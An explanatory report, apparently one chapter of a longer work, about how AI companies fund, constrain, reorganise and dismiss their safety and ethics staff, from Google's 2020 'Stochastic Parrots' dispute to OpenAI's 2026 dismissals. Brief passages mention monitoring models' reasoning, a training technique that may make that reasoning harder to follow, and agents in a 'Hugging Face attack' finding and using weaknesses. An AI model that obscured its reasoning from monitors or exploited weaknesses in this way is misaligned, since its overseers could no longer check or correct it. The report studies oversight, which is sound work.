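
The sources cited here do not show whether Anthropic or Google DeepMind gives safety research a larger share of its resources than OpenAI did. A comparison would need figures for the same kind of spending at each company. The cover of Anthropic's share filing has none, and neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice requires companies to publish them.

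OpenAI's 2023 pledge was for research into how to control much more capable models. The company's 2026 estimate that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered is easy to confuse with that pledge, but it refers to monitoring models while they work. A company could spend heavily on such monitoring and have nothing left for the research.

Percentages can also mislead when companies differ in size. A fifth of OpenAI's 2023 capacity was 0.04 gigawatts, almost the same as 2 percent of its 2025 capacity. A very large company could therefore give its safety researchers more computing power than OpenAI promised in 2023 while reporting a small percentage. To make the figures comparable, companies would have to publish the hours of chip use as well as the percentage, and say which research they counted.

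## Google's Ethical AI team and control over research papers

Google's Ethical AI team could do much of its work without many chips, the main thing OpenAI's Superalignment team lacked, but its members needed the company's permission to publish. Google gave permission dozens of times before refusing, in November 2020, to let one paper appear under its employees' names. Within three months, it had forced out both of the team's leaders.

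### A small team with a large reputation

Margaret Mitchell moved from Microsoft to Google in 2016 to work on bias in AI. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that managers there were nervous about the subject. They had held up Google's first paper on fairness in machine learning for months. Mitchell's own first paper, on detecting smiles equally well across races and genders, took rounds of meetings with lawyers. In late 2017 she formed a small team for ethical AI research.

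Timnit Gebru joined the team as co-lead in September 2018. Earlier that year, while Gebru was working at Microsoft, she and Joy Buolamwini of MIT had shown that commercial software for detecting gender in photos, including Microsoft's, was nearly perfect on white men and often wrong about Black women. Gebru kept her job, Microsoft issued a contrite statement, and its research lab promoted a newspaper article about the study on its homepage.

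The Google team had about a dozen members and had to rely on persuasion. Gmail's suggested replies stopped using gendered pronouns after one member spoke quietly with an engineer. The team also invented model cards, short documents that state where an algorithm works well and where it fails. Google's cloud division adopted them, and today's system cards descend from them. The team also helped persuade Google to limit a face-recognition service to identifying public figures for vetted media companies, which left some revenue to Microsoft and Amazon. But Mitchell sometimes had to write the code for a safeguard herself, because Google did not regularly assign engineers to such work.

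Google benefited from the team's good reputation. In October 2019 the company told journalists that its search engine now used BERT, a large language model (software that learns patterns of language from huge amounts of text). One journalist asked whether BERT would also learn sexist patterns. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, replied that the company checked for this, and cited the work of people like Mitchell and Gebru. VentureBeat noted that Google was still featuring Gebru in promotional material in May 2020.

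That September, 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models. Two other responsible AI teams attended, but no one from Gebru's team was invited, even though Dean had cited the team's leaders to reassure the press about one of these models.

### The argument of "Stochastic Parrots"

In the same month Gebru contacted Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and they decided to write about the risks of these models. Mitchell, three more of Gebru's Google colleagues and a graduate student joined them. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) surveyed existing studies and reported no new experiments.

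Bender and colleagues argued that developers were making models ever larger without considering the drawbacks. Training takes a lot of energy and money. The training text has to come mostly from the web, where some groups write far more than others, so a model absorbs dominant views and biases against marginalized people. Careful records of what a dataset contains would help, but the datasets had become too large for anyone to document. BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words, and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, on about 150 times as many. They called the backlog of undocumented data "documentation debt".

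"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" took its title from its argument that language models string words together from statistical patterns without understanding them, as a parrot repeats speech. It warned that readers could mistake the fluent result for meaning. It recommended weighing the environmental impact and financial cost before building a model, choosing and documenting its data carefully, and investing in research on alternatives to ever larger models.

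The draft dealt with technology used in Google's main business, search. *Timnit Gebru's ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics* (Schwab, 2021) reports that large language models were involved in almost every English query on Google, and Vice reported that search had just brought in $26.3 billion in a single quarter. The draft mentioned Google's BERT more than a dozen times, though it also discussed GPT-3. Google's researchers were meanwhile building larger successors to both.

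### From approval to exit

Gebru had told Google's communications department about the paper, and when she described it to Dean in October, he answered that he "would definitely learn from reading it". The authors submitted it for internal review on October 7 and received approval a day later, according to Vice. They then sent it to an academic conference.

About six weeks later Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google's research division, called Gebru to a video meeting with a few hours' notice. She told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names by November 27, the day after Thanksgiving. By Gebru's account, Kacholia said that product leaders and others had found the work unacceptable, but was vague about their reasons.

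Kacholia then gave Samy Bengio, Gebru's manager, a list of objections and told him to read it to Gebru without handing it over. Gebru's notes record complaints that the paper treated some topics "casually" and was too bleak. The objections also included the claim that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described. Gebru sent back six pages of answers and asked how she could revise the paper. Kacholia replied by asking for confirmation that either the paper would be withdrawn or the Google employees' names would be removed from it.

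On December 1 Gebru sent two emails. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave, after enough time to settle her team. She sent the second to an internal mailing list for women in Google's main AI lab and their allies. In it she accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and urged colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they made no difference. The full text of the second email is in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*.

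Kacholia answered the next day that Google could not accept the conditions and that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects". She added that parts of the message to the mailing list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

Google has since called this a resignation, while Gebru calls it a firing. She had offered to leave, but only on certain conditions and at a later date. Google accepted the offer but ended her employment before that date, which counts as a firing under California law, according to Vice. Either way, executives removed the team's co-leader within about a day of her challenging their decision, and she had nobody outside management to appeal to.

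### Dean's reasons and the staff's reply

Dean gave Google's reasons in an email to employees on December 3. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that it had gone to the conference before reviewers could respond. According to Dean, a group from several departments then found that it "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored too much relevant research, including newer work showing that large models could be far more energy-efficient and recent methods for reducing bias.

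Google employees published a rebuttal four days later. They said Bengio and a subject expert had approved the paper, and that nearly 30 colleagues had assessed it before formal review (VentureBeat, 2020). According to their data on the two-week rule, most approvals came just before a paper's deadline, and 41 percent came after it. Dean was probably right about the rule, but Google enforced it against one paper when a large share of its researchers broke it.

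His complaints about missing research are harder to dismiss, since a survey that leaves out the most encouraging results can mislead its readers. But missing citations can usually be added, and the authors had more than a month before the final version was due. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper. Julien Cornebise of University College London, who had seen a draft, called it "very solid and well-researched", according to Bio-IT World's *Google Wades Into Controversy with Dismissal of AI Ethicist Timnit Gebru* (2020).

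Google could reasonably hold its researchers to a higher standard than a conference does, so outside approval doesn't settle whether Google's concern was quality. The way it handled the paper is stronger evidence. A company worried about quality would normally tell the authors what to fix, but Google gave them no written feedback, no reviewers' names and no chance to revise. Google also objected that its own systems avoided the problems, which was a defense of its products.

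Commercial interest may not fully explain the decision. Simonite could not establish who decided to suppress the paper or why. Some employees suspected a turf battle with responsible AI teams that were closer to the product groups. Gebru had also clashed with managers for two years over the treatment of women and Black employees, and she believed racism and sexism contributed to her removal. Google said managers had been guarded with their feedback partly because they feared she would spread it within the company. Other researchers there said they could usually resolve such objections by talking with their managers, so a less outspoken author might have saved the same paper.

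Mitchell had told executives that publishing the paper would support Google's case that it could police itself. She did not persuade them, but the company could not stop the paper altogether. It appeared in March 2021 under the names of Bender, the graduate student, Gebru and "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Bender (2021) credited Mitchell and the three other Google contributors by name in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, the slides for a talk.

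### The review of sensitive topics

The dispute drew attention to a wider change in how Google checked its scientists' work. In 2020 the company told researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on certain subjects, according to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020). These included bias in Google's own services, face analysis, the oil industry, China, religion, and systems that recommend content. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a fuller version of the same story, describes changes to three papers other than Gebru's.

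| Subject of the paper | In the draft | After Google's intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation systems | Concerns about disinformation, discrimination and political polarization; a mention of YouTube | Systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content; no Google products |
| Translation | A reference to mistakes by Google Translate | A softer reference, with the correction of errors mentioned separately |
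| Language models that reveal their training data | Possible breaches of copyright and European privacy law | Legal risks removed |
| Risks of large language models ("Stochastic Parrots") | Bias, energy use, undocumented data | No edits offered; withdraw it or remove the Google names |

It is unclear whether "Stochastic Parrots" went through this review. Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails over the paper on training data. Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained in an internal message about lawyers' changes to what was apparently the same paper, and compared the changes to "Big Brother stepping in".

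Google had some legitimate reasons for such checks. If its own scientists wrote that a Google system might break European law, an opposing lawyer could quote them in court. The manager who asked for a positive tone in the recommendation paper also wrote that the authors should not "hide from the real challenges". But a reader of the published version would have learned nearly the opposite of the draft's warning.

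The four disputed papers would be about 2 percent of the more than 200 papers on responsible AI that Dean said Google's researchers had published in the previous year. That percentage understates the problem, because the known cases all involved Google's products or the technology behind them, which its own researchers were unusually well placed to study. It also excludes any papers that researchers decided not to write. One employee familiar with the reviews told Simonite that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising.

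The Ethical AI team could thus publish fairly freely on bias in general, and Google gained credit when it did, though lawyers had been wary even of Mitchell's paper on smiles. The team had much less freedom when a paper concerned an important product. Microsoft's calm response to Gebru's earlier study shows that a company can tolerate such criticism from its own staff, but gender detection mattered much less to Microsoft's business than search did to Google's.

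In April 2021 some founding editors of a new AI ethics journal proposed that industry researchers disclose who had vetted their papers and how. A company's lawyers could still review papers under such a rule, but readers would know about it. Gebru had asked Google for similar information.

### Mitchell's firing

After Gebru's exit, Mitchell used an automated script to search her work email for notes she had kept on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her account on January 20, 2021, saying she had set off a security system. It fired her on February 19, saying she had violated its code of conduct and security policies, including by the "exfiltration" of confidential business documents. Her lawyers said Google fired her after she raised "concerns of race and gender equity".

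Both accounts could be accurate. Someone collecting evidence against her employer can easily break company document rules, and an employer with a grievance against her may be quicker to enforce them. Google was a party to the dispute and also judged whether the employee had broken its rules, as OpenAI did in its 2026 dismissals.

Grant and Bass (2021) reported in *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* that Google had put its responsible AI teams under Marian Croak a day before firing Mitchell. Gebru had told Croak and other executives about the paper, and Croak had asked to see a copy. Dean apologized for a lack of sensitivity in handling Gebru's departure and said that progress on diversity would count in top executives' performance reviews. He also promised researchers firmer guidance on the company's goals. Gebru had asked for a more transparent review, and Google responded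 by giving more people a say in it. A Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers and product teams.

### The promise to double the staff

In May 2021, amid protests, resignations and the loss of a conference sponsorship, Croak announced that her team would double to 200 researchers "in the coming years". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would also increase the budget of a group that checked code and products for harm. Croak said that neglecting ethics "severely damages the brand", according to *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Kanebridge News.

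Tech Brew's *What on earth are they doing?* (2021) reported that Google's promise to double the team to 200 people had no deadline and that Google would not give funding details. At least one member of the team learned of the promise from the news. The starting size was also unclear. Doubling to 200 implies a team of about 100, which Google had assembled by merging ten groups, while Gebru and Mitchell's original team had a dozen people. Google also claimed to have hundreds of people working on responsible AI, so whether it already had more than 200 depended on who was counted.

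A year later Google declined to say how many people it had added. In Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022), Alex Hanna, who had left the team that February, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Croak said only that the teams were continuing to grow. Hanna was a critic and had left nine months after Google promised an expansion that was meant to take years, so her statement shows at most that progress was slow.

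In January 2023 the responsible AI team lost at least three members in layoffs, including its head of governance and programs, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation. Google cut about 6 percent of its workforce in that round, so three losses from a team of 100 would not have been unusual. No published figure shows that the team reached the promised 200. Google probably had not kept the promise by early 2023, but outsiders could not prove that Google had broken it, because the company never set a date or gave a count.

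More staff would not have given the team a veto. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Croak's division, told Tech Brew in 2022 that search, advertising and YouTube did not have to get ethics reviews from it. Teams that received user complaints, such as YouTube's, did ask for help, and Lemoine thought Google was heading in the right direction. Dylan Baker, a former member of the Ethical AI team, said Google could still "fire everybody tomorrow" however much money it spent on the group.

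Google also continued to control its researchers' papers. Hanna called the publication review arbitrary because the result depended heavily on the reviewer, and Google would not say whether it had changed the process. In late 2022 El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, a research scientist, co-wrote a paper with a mathematical argument that large AI models could not be both robust and private. Google questioned his participation under its name, so he used his university affiliation instead. He left the company in February 2023.

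That spring, two employees said that ethics reviews were required for research papers but still almost entirely voluntary for products outside the cloud division. Product launches did have to pass other checks, including a strict one on child safety.

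## What safety staff may say to outsiders

Google's reviewers controlled what its scientists published while employed there. OpenAI also tried to control what its staff said after leaving, until the terms became public in May 2024.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid its employees partly in equity, which vested, or became fully earned, gradually over several years. A company normally can't take back vested equity, but OpenAI's contracts gave it a way to do so. The company told employees who resigned that they had to sign a separation agreement to keep their vested equity. The agreement included a non-disparagement clause, a promise never to criticize OpenAI, and forbade them to reveal that the clause existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later criticized the company, could lose the equity.

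The official deadline was 60 days, but some people received papers that expired after seven. Because OpenAI was a private company, staff could usually sell their equity only in sales that it organized. Its documents also allowed it to exclude people from those sales, so a critic might keep equity worth millions on paper but be unable to sell it.

OpenAI had used such terms since at least 2019. They stayed secret for so long because people who signed couldn't mention them and people who refused stood to lose a lot of money. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from the governance team in April 2024, refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, which by his own account was about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Because he hadn't signed, he was free to describe the terms, and Vox published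 an article about them on May 17.

Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He called the clause an embarrassment and said he hadn't known about it. Vox then published the April 2023 company documents that created the power to take back equity, which Altman had signed. His signature doesn't prove that he knew about the clause, since chief executives sign many papers without studying every clause. But Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign or lose the equity.

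Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the non-disparagement clause, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them, but they still had to keep its confidential information secret.

Even if Altman was right that OpenAI never took back any equity, the threat of doing so may have kept many people quiet, though nobody knows how many.

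### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that AI companies know much more than governments about the risks of their systems and have little obligation to share what they know. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave employees little protection, because these laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, and many of the dangers that worried the signatories came from legal conduct.

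They asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and don't punish critics by withholding vested equity.
2. Provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. Let current and former staff raise such concerns in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
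4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had conceded much of the first request two weeks earlier. The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because it lets an employee decide whether the other channels have failed and whether the danger justifies revealing a secret. The signatories limited it by agreeing that people should first use a proper anonymous channel, once one exists, and should never reveal more than necessary. A company that granted the second request by creating such a channel would therefore have had less to fear from the fourth.

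OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and mentioned its anonymous hotline and new safety committee. A hotline to the company meets only part of the second request, which also covered regulators and an independent organization.

### Publishing on risk

That August, Kokotajlo told Fortune that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced which research the company considered appropriate to publish. He described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish work on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was proud of its safety record, but did not address publication. Kokotajlo's claim is fairly weak evidence by itself, because he had left four months earlier after a bitter dispute and the article did not identify any paper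 that OpenAI had blocked.

Miles Brundage is a better witness because he left on friendly terms. He had led OpenAI's policy research, then advised the company on its readiness for AGI, and had helped write several versions of its publication rules. When he resigned in October 2024, after six years, he wrote that some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry, but "for me the constraints have become too much". He also wanted to be independent, among other reasons, and felt he had already told the company's leaders most of what he thought they should do. OpenAI said it supported his decision and had offered to help with his new work, but it didn't explain what the constraints were or whether they had become tighter.

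Economists at OpenAI made a similar complaint. WIRED reported in December 2025 that at least two had left the company's economic research team, partly because they thought OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy. OpenAI disputed this. The complaints came from people in different jobs over more than a year, so they probably reflect more than one man's grievance. But OpenAI has also published detailed accounts of its own failures, including the Hugging Face attack, and outsiders have no list of rejected papers to compare with the published ones.

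### What the law protects

California's SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate or fix the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident, of certain kinds, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

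A company can't use a contract to block such a report, so an exit agreement could no longer lawfully stop a safety researcher from taking a qualifying concern to the attorney general. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If a dismissal goes to court, the employee has to show that a protected report contributed to it. The company must then meet a demanding standard, proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. But an engineer outside safety work has to rely mainly on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct.

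Since August 2026, an older European Union whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act. It covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. They can report to their company or to the authorities, and may go public if nobody acts in time or if the danger to the public is imminent. The report has to concern a breach of law, but the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce severe risks, so a worker could present many serious worries as breaches. The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it is uncertain how much it helps an employee in San Francisco.

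The United States has no equivalent federal law. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025). In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, his office blamed AI companies' severance and confidentiality agreements for discouraging staff from approaching the government. Whistleblowers had already complained to the US securities regulator in July 2024 that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities.

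According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, the bill would let workers take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. A worker whose employer retaliated could win reinstatement and double back pay. The bill was still in committee in June 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new session in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft for a much broader law from Rep. Obernolte's office, also included protection from retaliation for AI whistleblowers in June 2026.

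Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) thought in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the Senate bill met most of the requirements for a strong law, but warned that it could leave out contract evaluators and employees who report violations of state AI laws. A researcher who discovered that a company had broken SB 53 might therefore have to rely on SB 53 for protection.

| Rules | Who is protected | Whom they may tell | Main gaps |
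|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate or fix the problem | Contractors, outside evaluators, most engineers; disclosures to the press or public |
| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants | Employer and authorities; the public in limited cases | Dangers that break no law |
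| US Senate bill (not passed) | Current and former AI employees | Congress, Justice Department, managers | Some contracted evaluators; breaches of state AI law |

None of these rules gives an employee a general right to share confidential information with a private evaluator such as METR, even one the company has invited in. This gap became important at OpenAI in the fall of 2026.

### The October 2026 dismissals

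On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside organization that evaluates AI. OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). The company did not say what the information was.

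A week later the three published a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had acted within the company's norms at the time. Each also described on X the reason OpenAI had given for firing them. The table combines the letter with those posts, as reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid 'suspicious' exit claims* (The News International, 2026).

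| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason given, by the researcher's account | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack; research on monitoring models' reasoning | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and the company was still writing its policies for the investigation |
| Wang | Co-led the safety cases program | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |
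| Balesni | Tests of alignment; talks with other companies on keeping models monitorable | He had talked too much to outside safety organizations | Board members and executives knew of the work; he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material |

The researchers also denied leaking information for an article in The Information about Astra. The article concerned a technique that might make the model's reasoning harder to follow. Korbak and Balesni had worked on this problem, and Korbak and colleagues wrote that the leak had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard a rumor about a shared memo written for the board. They wrote that OpenAI had never raised it with them, so they'd had no chance to answer it.

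OpenAI responded on October 9 that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that it did not fire people for raising concerns. A spokesperson alleged a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an evaluation group, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. The company didn't directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the three had broken or how it protects employees who speak up.

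Neither side disputes that Korbak was the contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in, that Wang opened an executive's email she should not have seen, or that Balesni gave material to people outside the company. OpenAI has praised all three for their safety work. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers had permission and about what else, if anything, they did. OpenAI has not published the evidence that would settle either question.

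All three had publicly voiced concerns about AI in September. Balesni put the chance that AI would kill everyone at more than 10 percent, and Wang warned about racing toward AI that improves itself. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and that he was very happy to be allowed to say it. But 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for slowing the most advanced AI work, which makes it less likely that OpenAI fired these three simply for their opinions. Korbak and Balesni both linked their dismissals to contact with outside safety groups. That contact is a more plausible cause, although it doesn't explain Wang's dismissal.

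OpenAI could have good reasons for saying so little in public, since describing a secret can reveal it and former employees can sue over accusations. These reasons don't explain why, according to Korbak, the company never gave him its explanation in writing. He said the head of safety told him in a meeting that they no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

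Korbak and colleagues ended with three recommendations:

- OpenAI should keep its promise to place independent evaluators inside the company, with continuing access like an employee's, and should not use the dismissals as an excuse to limit their work.
- It should preserve the ability to monitor its most advanced models. As long as companies rely on monitoring for safety, they should not adopt designs that make it harder.
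- It should publicly reaffirm that staff can raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out clearly how they may work with outside safety organizations.

OpenAI agreed with these recommendations in an internal memo, according to Bot Mutiny. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reported that the company also said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors.

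### Company secrets and outside evaluators

OpenAI has reasons to limit what its staff share. Files from the Hugging Face investigation could show an attacker which weaknesses the agents found and how they used them, and a small nonprofit may have weaker security than OpenAI. Details of a new training technique could help a competitor catch up and make the race between companies more dangerous. An employee who decides alone that a rule doesn't apply also puts the company at risk, even when the decision turns out to be right.

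But an outside evaluator can't ask for a document without knowing it exists. In an investigation like METR's, someone inside the company has to explain which records it keeps, what they mean and what might be missing. If a lawyer must approve every message that person sends, the company decides what the investigators learn. An employee who fears for his job may also answer only the questions they think to ask.

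Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make other staff afraid to talk to outsiders. If Korbak did send METR something he had no right to share, his former colleagues don't know what it was, so they are safest telling evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this fear without revealing what he sent by telling staff what kind of conduct it had punished and what they may still do.

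It would help if the company and the evaluator agreed, before an investigation starts, on what the contact may share freely, what needs approval and what is off limits. They could also keep a record of everything that passes between them. Disputes could go to the board's safety committee rather than to the managers whose work the evaluator is examining. Such rules would slow things down a little and couldn't cover every document that an unprecedented incident might involve, but the contact would at least know when to ask.

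Financial auditors depend less on a company's goodwill. In Britain, the law entitles a company's auditor to demand information from any employee and makes it a crime to knowingly give a misleading answer. METR has to negotiate its access to an AI company in a contract, and an employee who helps it too freely may have no legal protection.

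## Merging, spreading out and closing teams

A company can change what its safety staff are able to do by moving them to other groups, which attracts less attention than dismissing them. Companies usually describe these moves as embedding, which means placing safety or ethics staff inside product or research groups instead of in a separate team. Some companies mean it, and the work improves, but others may use the word to close a team quietly. The press statements are much the same in both cases, so outsiders have to look at what happened to the people and the work.

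### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules for AI, and Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply them. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, a former employee said people would read the office's principles and not know what to do with them. To help them, the team created new rules and tools, such as a role-playing game in which designers imagined how a product might hurt someone. At its largest, in 2020, the team had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers.

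In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, explained the decision in a meeting, and Platformer obtained a recording. He said that Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, were applying "very very high" pressure to get OpenAI's latest models to customers fast. One employee asked him to reconsider, and he refused because the pressure would remain the same. When staff asked about the team's future, he said it was not "going away" but "evolving", with more of the work happening inside product teams.

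The team lasted about five more months. On March 6, 2023, its seven remaining members joined a video call with Montgomery and learned that Microsoft was eliminating the team. Microsoft was laying off 10,000 people at the time, but that was less than 5 percent of its workforce, and a proportionate cut would probably have spared all seven.

In the recording, Montgomery gave speed as the reason for the cut and brought up the benefits of working inside product teams only when staff asked whether their team would survive. The recording is better evidence of Microsoft's reasons than the company's public statements, because he was talking to his own staff and had no outsiders to impress.

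Microsoft replied that it had spent six years adding people, in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI, who were accountable for putting its principles into practice. It told Bove (2023), in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, that "hundreds" of employees worked on AI ethics. According to *Microsoft eliminates its Ethics and Society unit*, it had also kept related teams that advised senior leaders and helped put responsible AI tools into its cloud service. The company's own later figures are fairly consistent with this reply, showing that its full-time responsible AI staff grew considerably over the following year.

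Those totals don't show whether anyone took over the closed team's specific work. In 2022 the team had studied Bing Image Creator, which uses an OpenAI model to make pictures from written descriptions. It found that a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, could produce images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own. In a memo, the team proposed blocking the names of living artists and setting up a marketplace that would offer an artist's real work to anyone who searched for their name. It relied heavily on the risk to Microsoft's brand to make its case, as ethics staff at other companies have learned to do.

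Employees say Microsoft adopted neither proposal before it launched the tool in several test countries. Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both could be true if it made other changes. A year later, OpenAI released a new image model designed to refuse requests for the style of a living artist, and Microsoft put that model into Image Creator. The team's first idea was evidently practical, but Microsoft got a similar safeguard from a supplier, after the people who had proposed the idea were gone.

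### Meta and Google

Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen engineers and ethics researchers, in September 2022. It told Bove that most of them had stayed at the company and now worked directly with product teams. The same year, Meta began to decentralize its separate Responsible AI unit. In March 2023 the unit's director, Esteban Arcaute, said that responsible AI "continues to be a priority". That November Meta split up the unit and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products.

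Microsoft and Meta both moved much of the work into product groups, assured people that it still mattered, and then closed what remained of the central team. Two companies are too few to establish a rule, but a small central team is easy to close once the company can point to all the people doing similar work elsewhere.

Google's Responsible Innovation team reviewed projects against the company's 2018 AI principles. Its members included specialists in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. BTW Media's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog* reported that the team carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023. Gennai, who founded the team and led its disputed review of Bard, left the team early in 2024. Google moved 90 percent of the team to trust and safety, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures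 its responsible AI innovation team*, and said the work would continue in a stronger form.

That April, Google's chief executive moved other responsible AI teams from the research division into Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled" (Pichai, *Building for our AI future*). He said the change would make responsibility clearer at every level.

In August 2026 Google moved a 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying chatbots' psychological effects on users. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, says some members feared they would see less of the work on Gemini, Google's main AI model, and would no longer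 know which questions to ask its developers. Several asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

Google said it was "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together", whereas in 2024 it had wanted such teams closer to the models. Almost any reorganisation brings a team closer to some part of the company, so closeness alone explains very little. Google may have learned in those two years that its scattered teams were duplicating work, and nobody has shown that the staff's fears came true. But testers who need access to unreleased models had a specific reason to stay where they were, and their new division has an interest in how their findings look to governments.

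### OpenAI's teams after Superalignment

OpenAI has reorganized so often that it is hard to follow a single piece of work. In October 2024, five months after dispersing its Superalignment team, it also broke up its AGI Readiness team. Miles Brundage, the team's senior adviser, was resigning, and he told colleagues where its people and projects would go in a message published by the newsletter Obsolete. The economists, who had been part of the team until recently, would work under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The other members would join various teams, and some projects would move to Mission Alignment, a team that Joshua Achiam was building.

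Few companies give that much detail, which outsiders can use to check what happened next. The economists still had a subject to work on and a manager, although at least two later quit, partly over limits on what they could publish.

The projects that went to Mission Alignment were less secure. Altman had announced the team in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In early 2026, about 16 months after Brundage handed over the projects, OpenAI disbanded the team, transferred its seven employees and made its leader, Achiam, "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam resigned that July. Some of the projects may be finished or running elsewhere, but outsiders can't tell because Brundage's message didn't name them.

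(Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* treats Mission Alignment as the apparent successor to Superalignment. The names are similar but the jobs weren't, since Superalignment ran experiments on how to control very capable models.)

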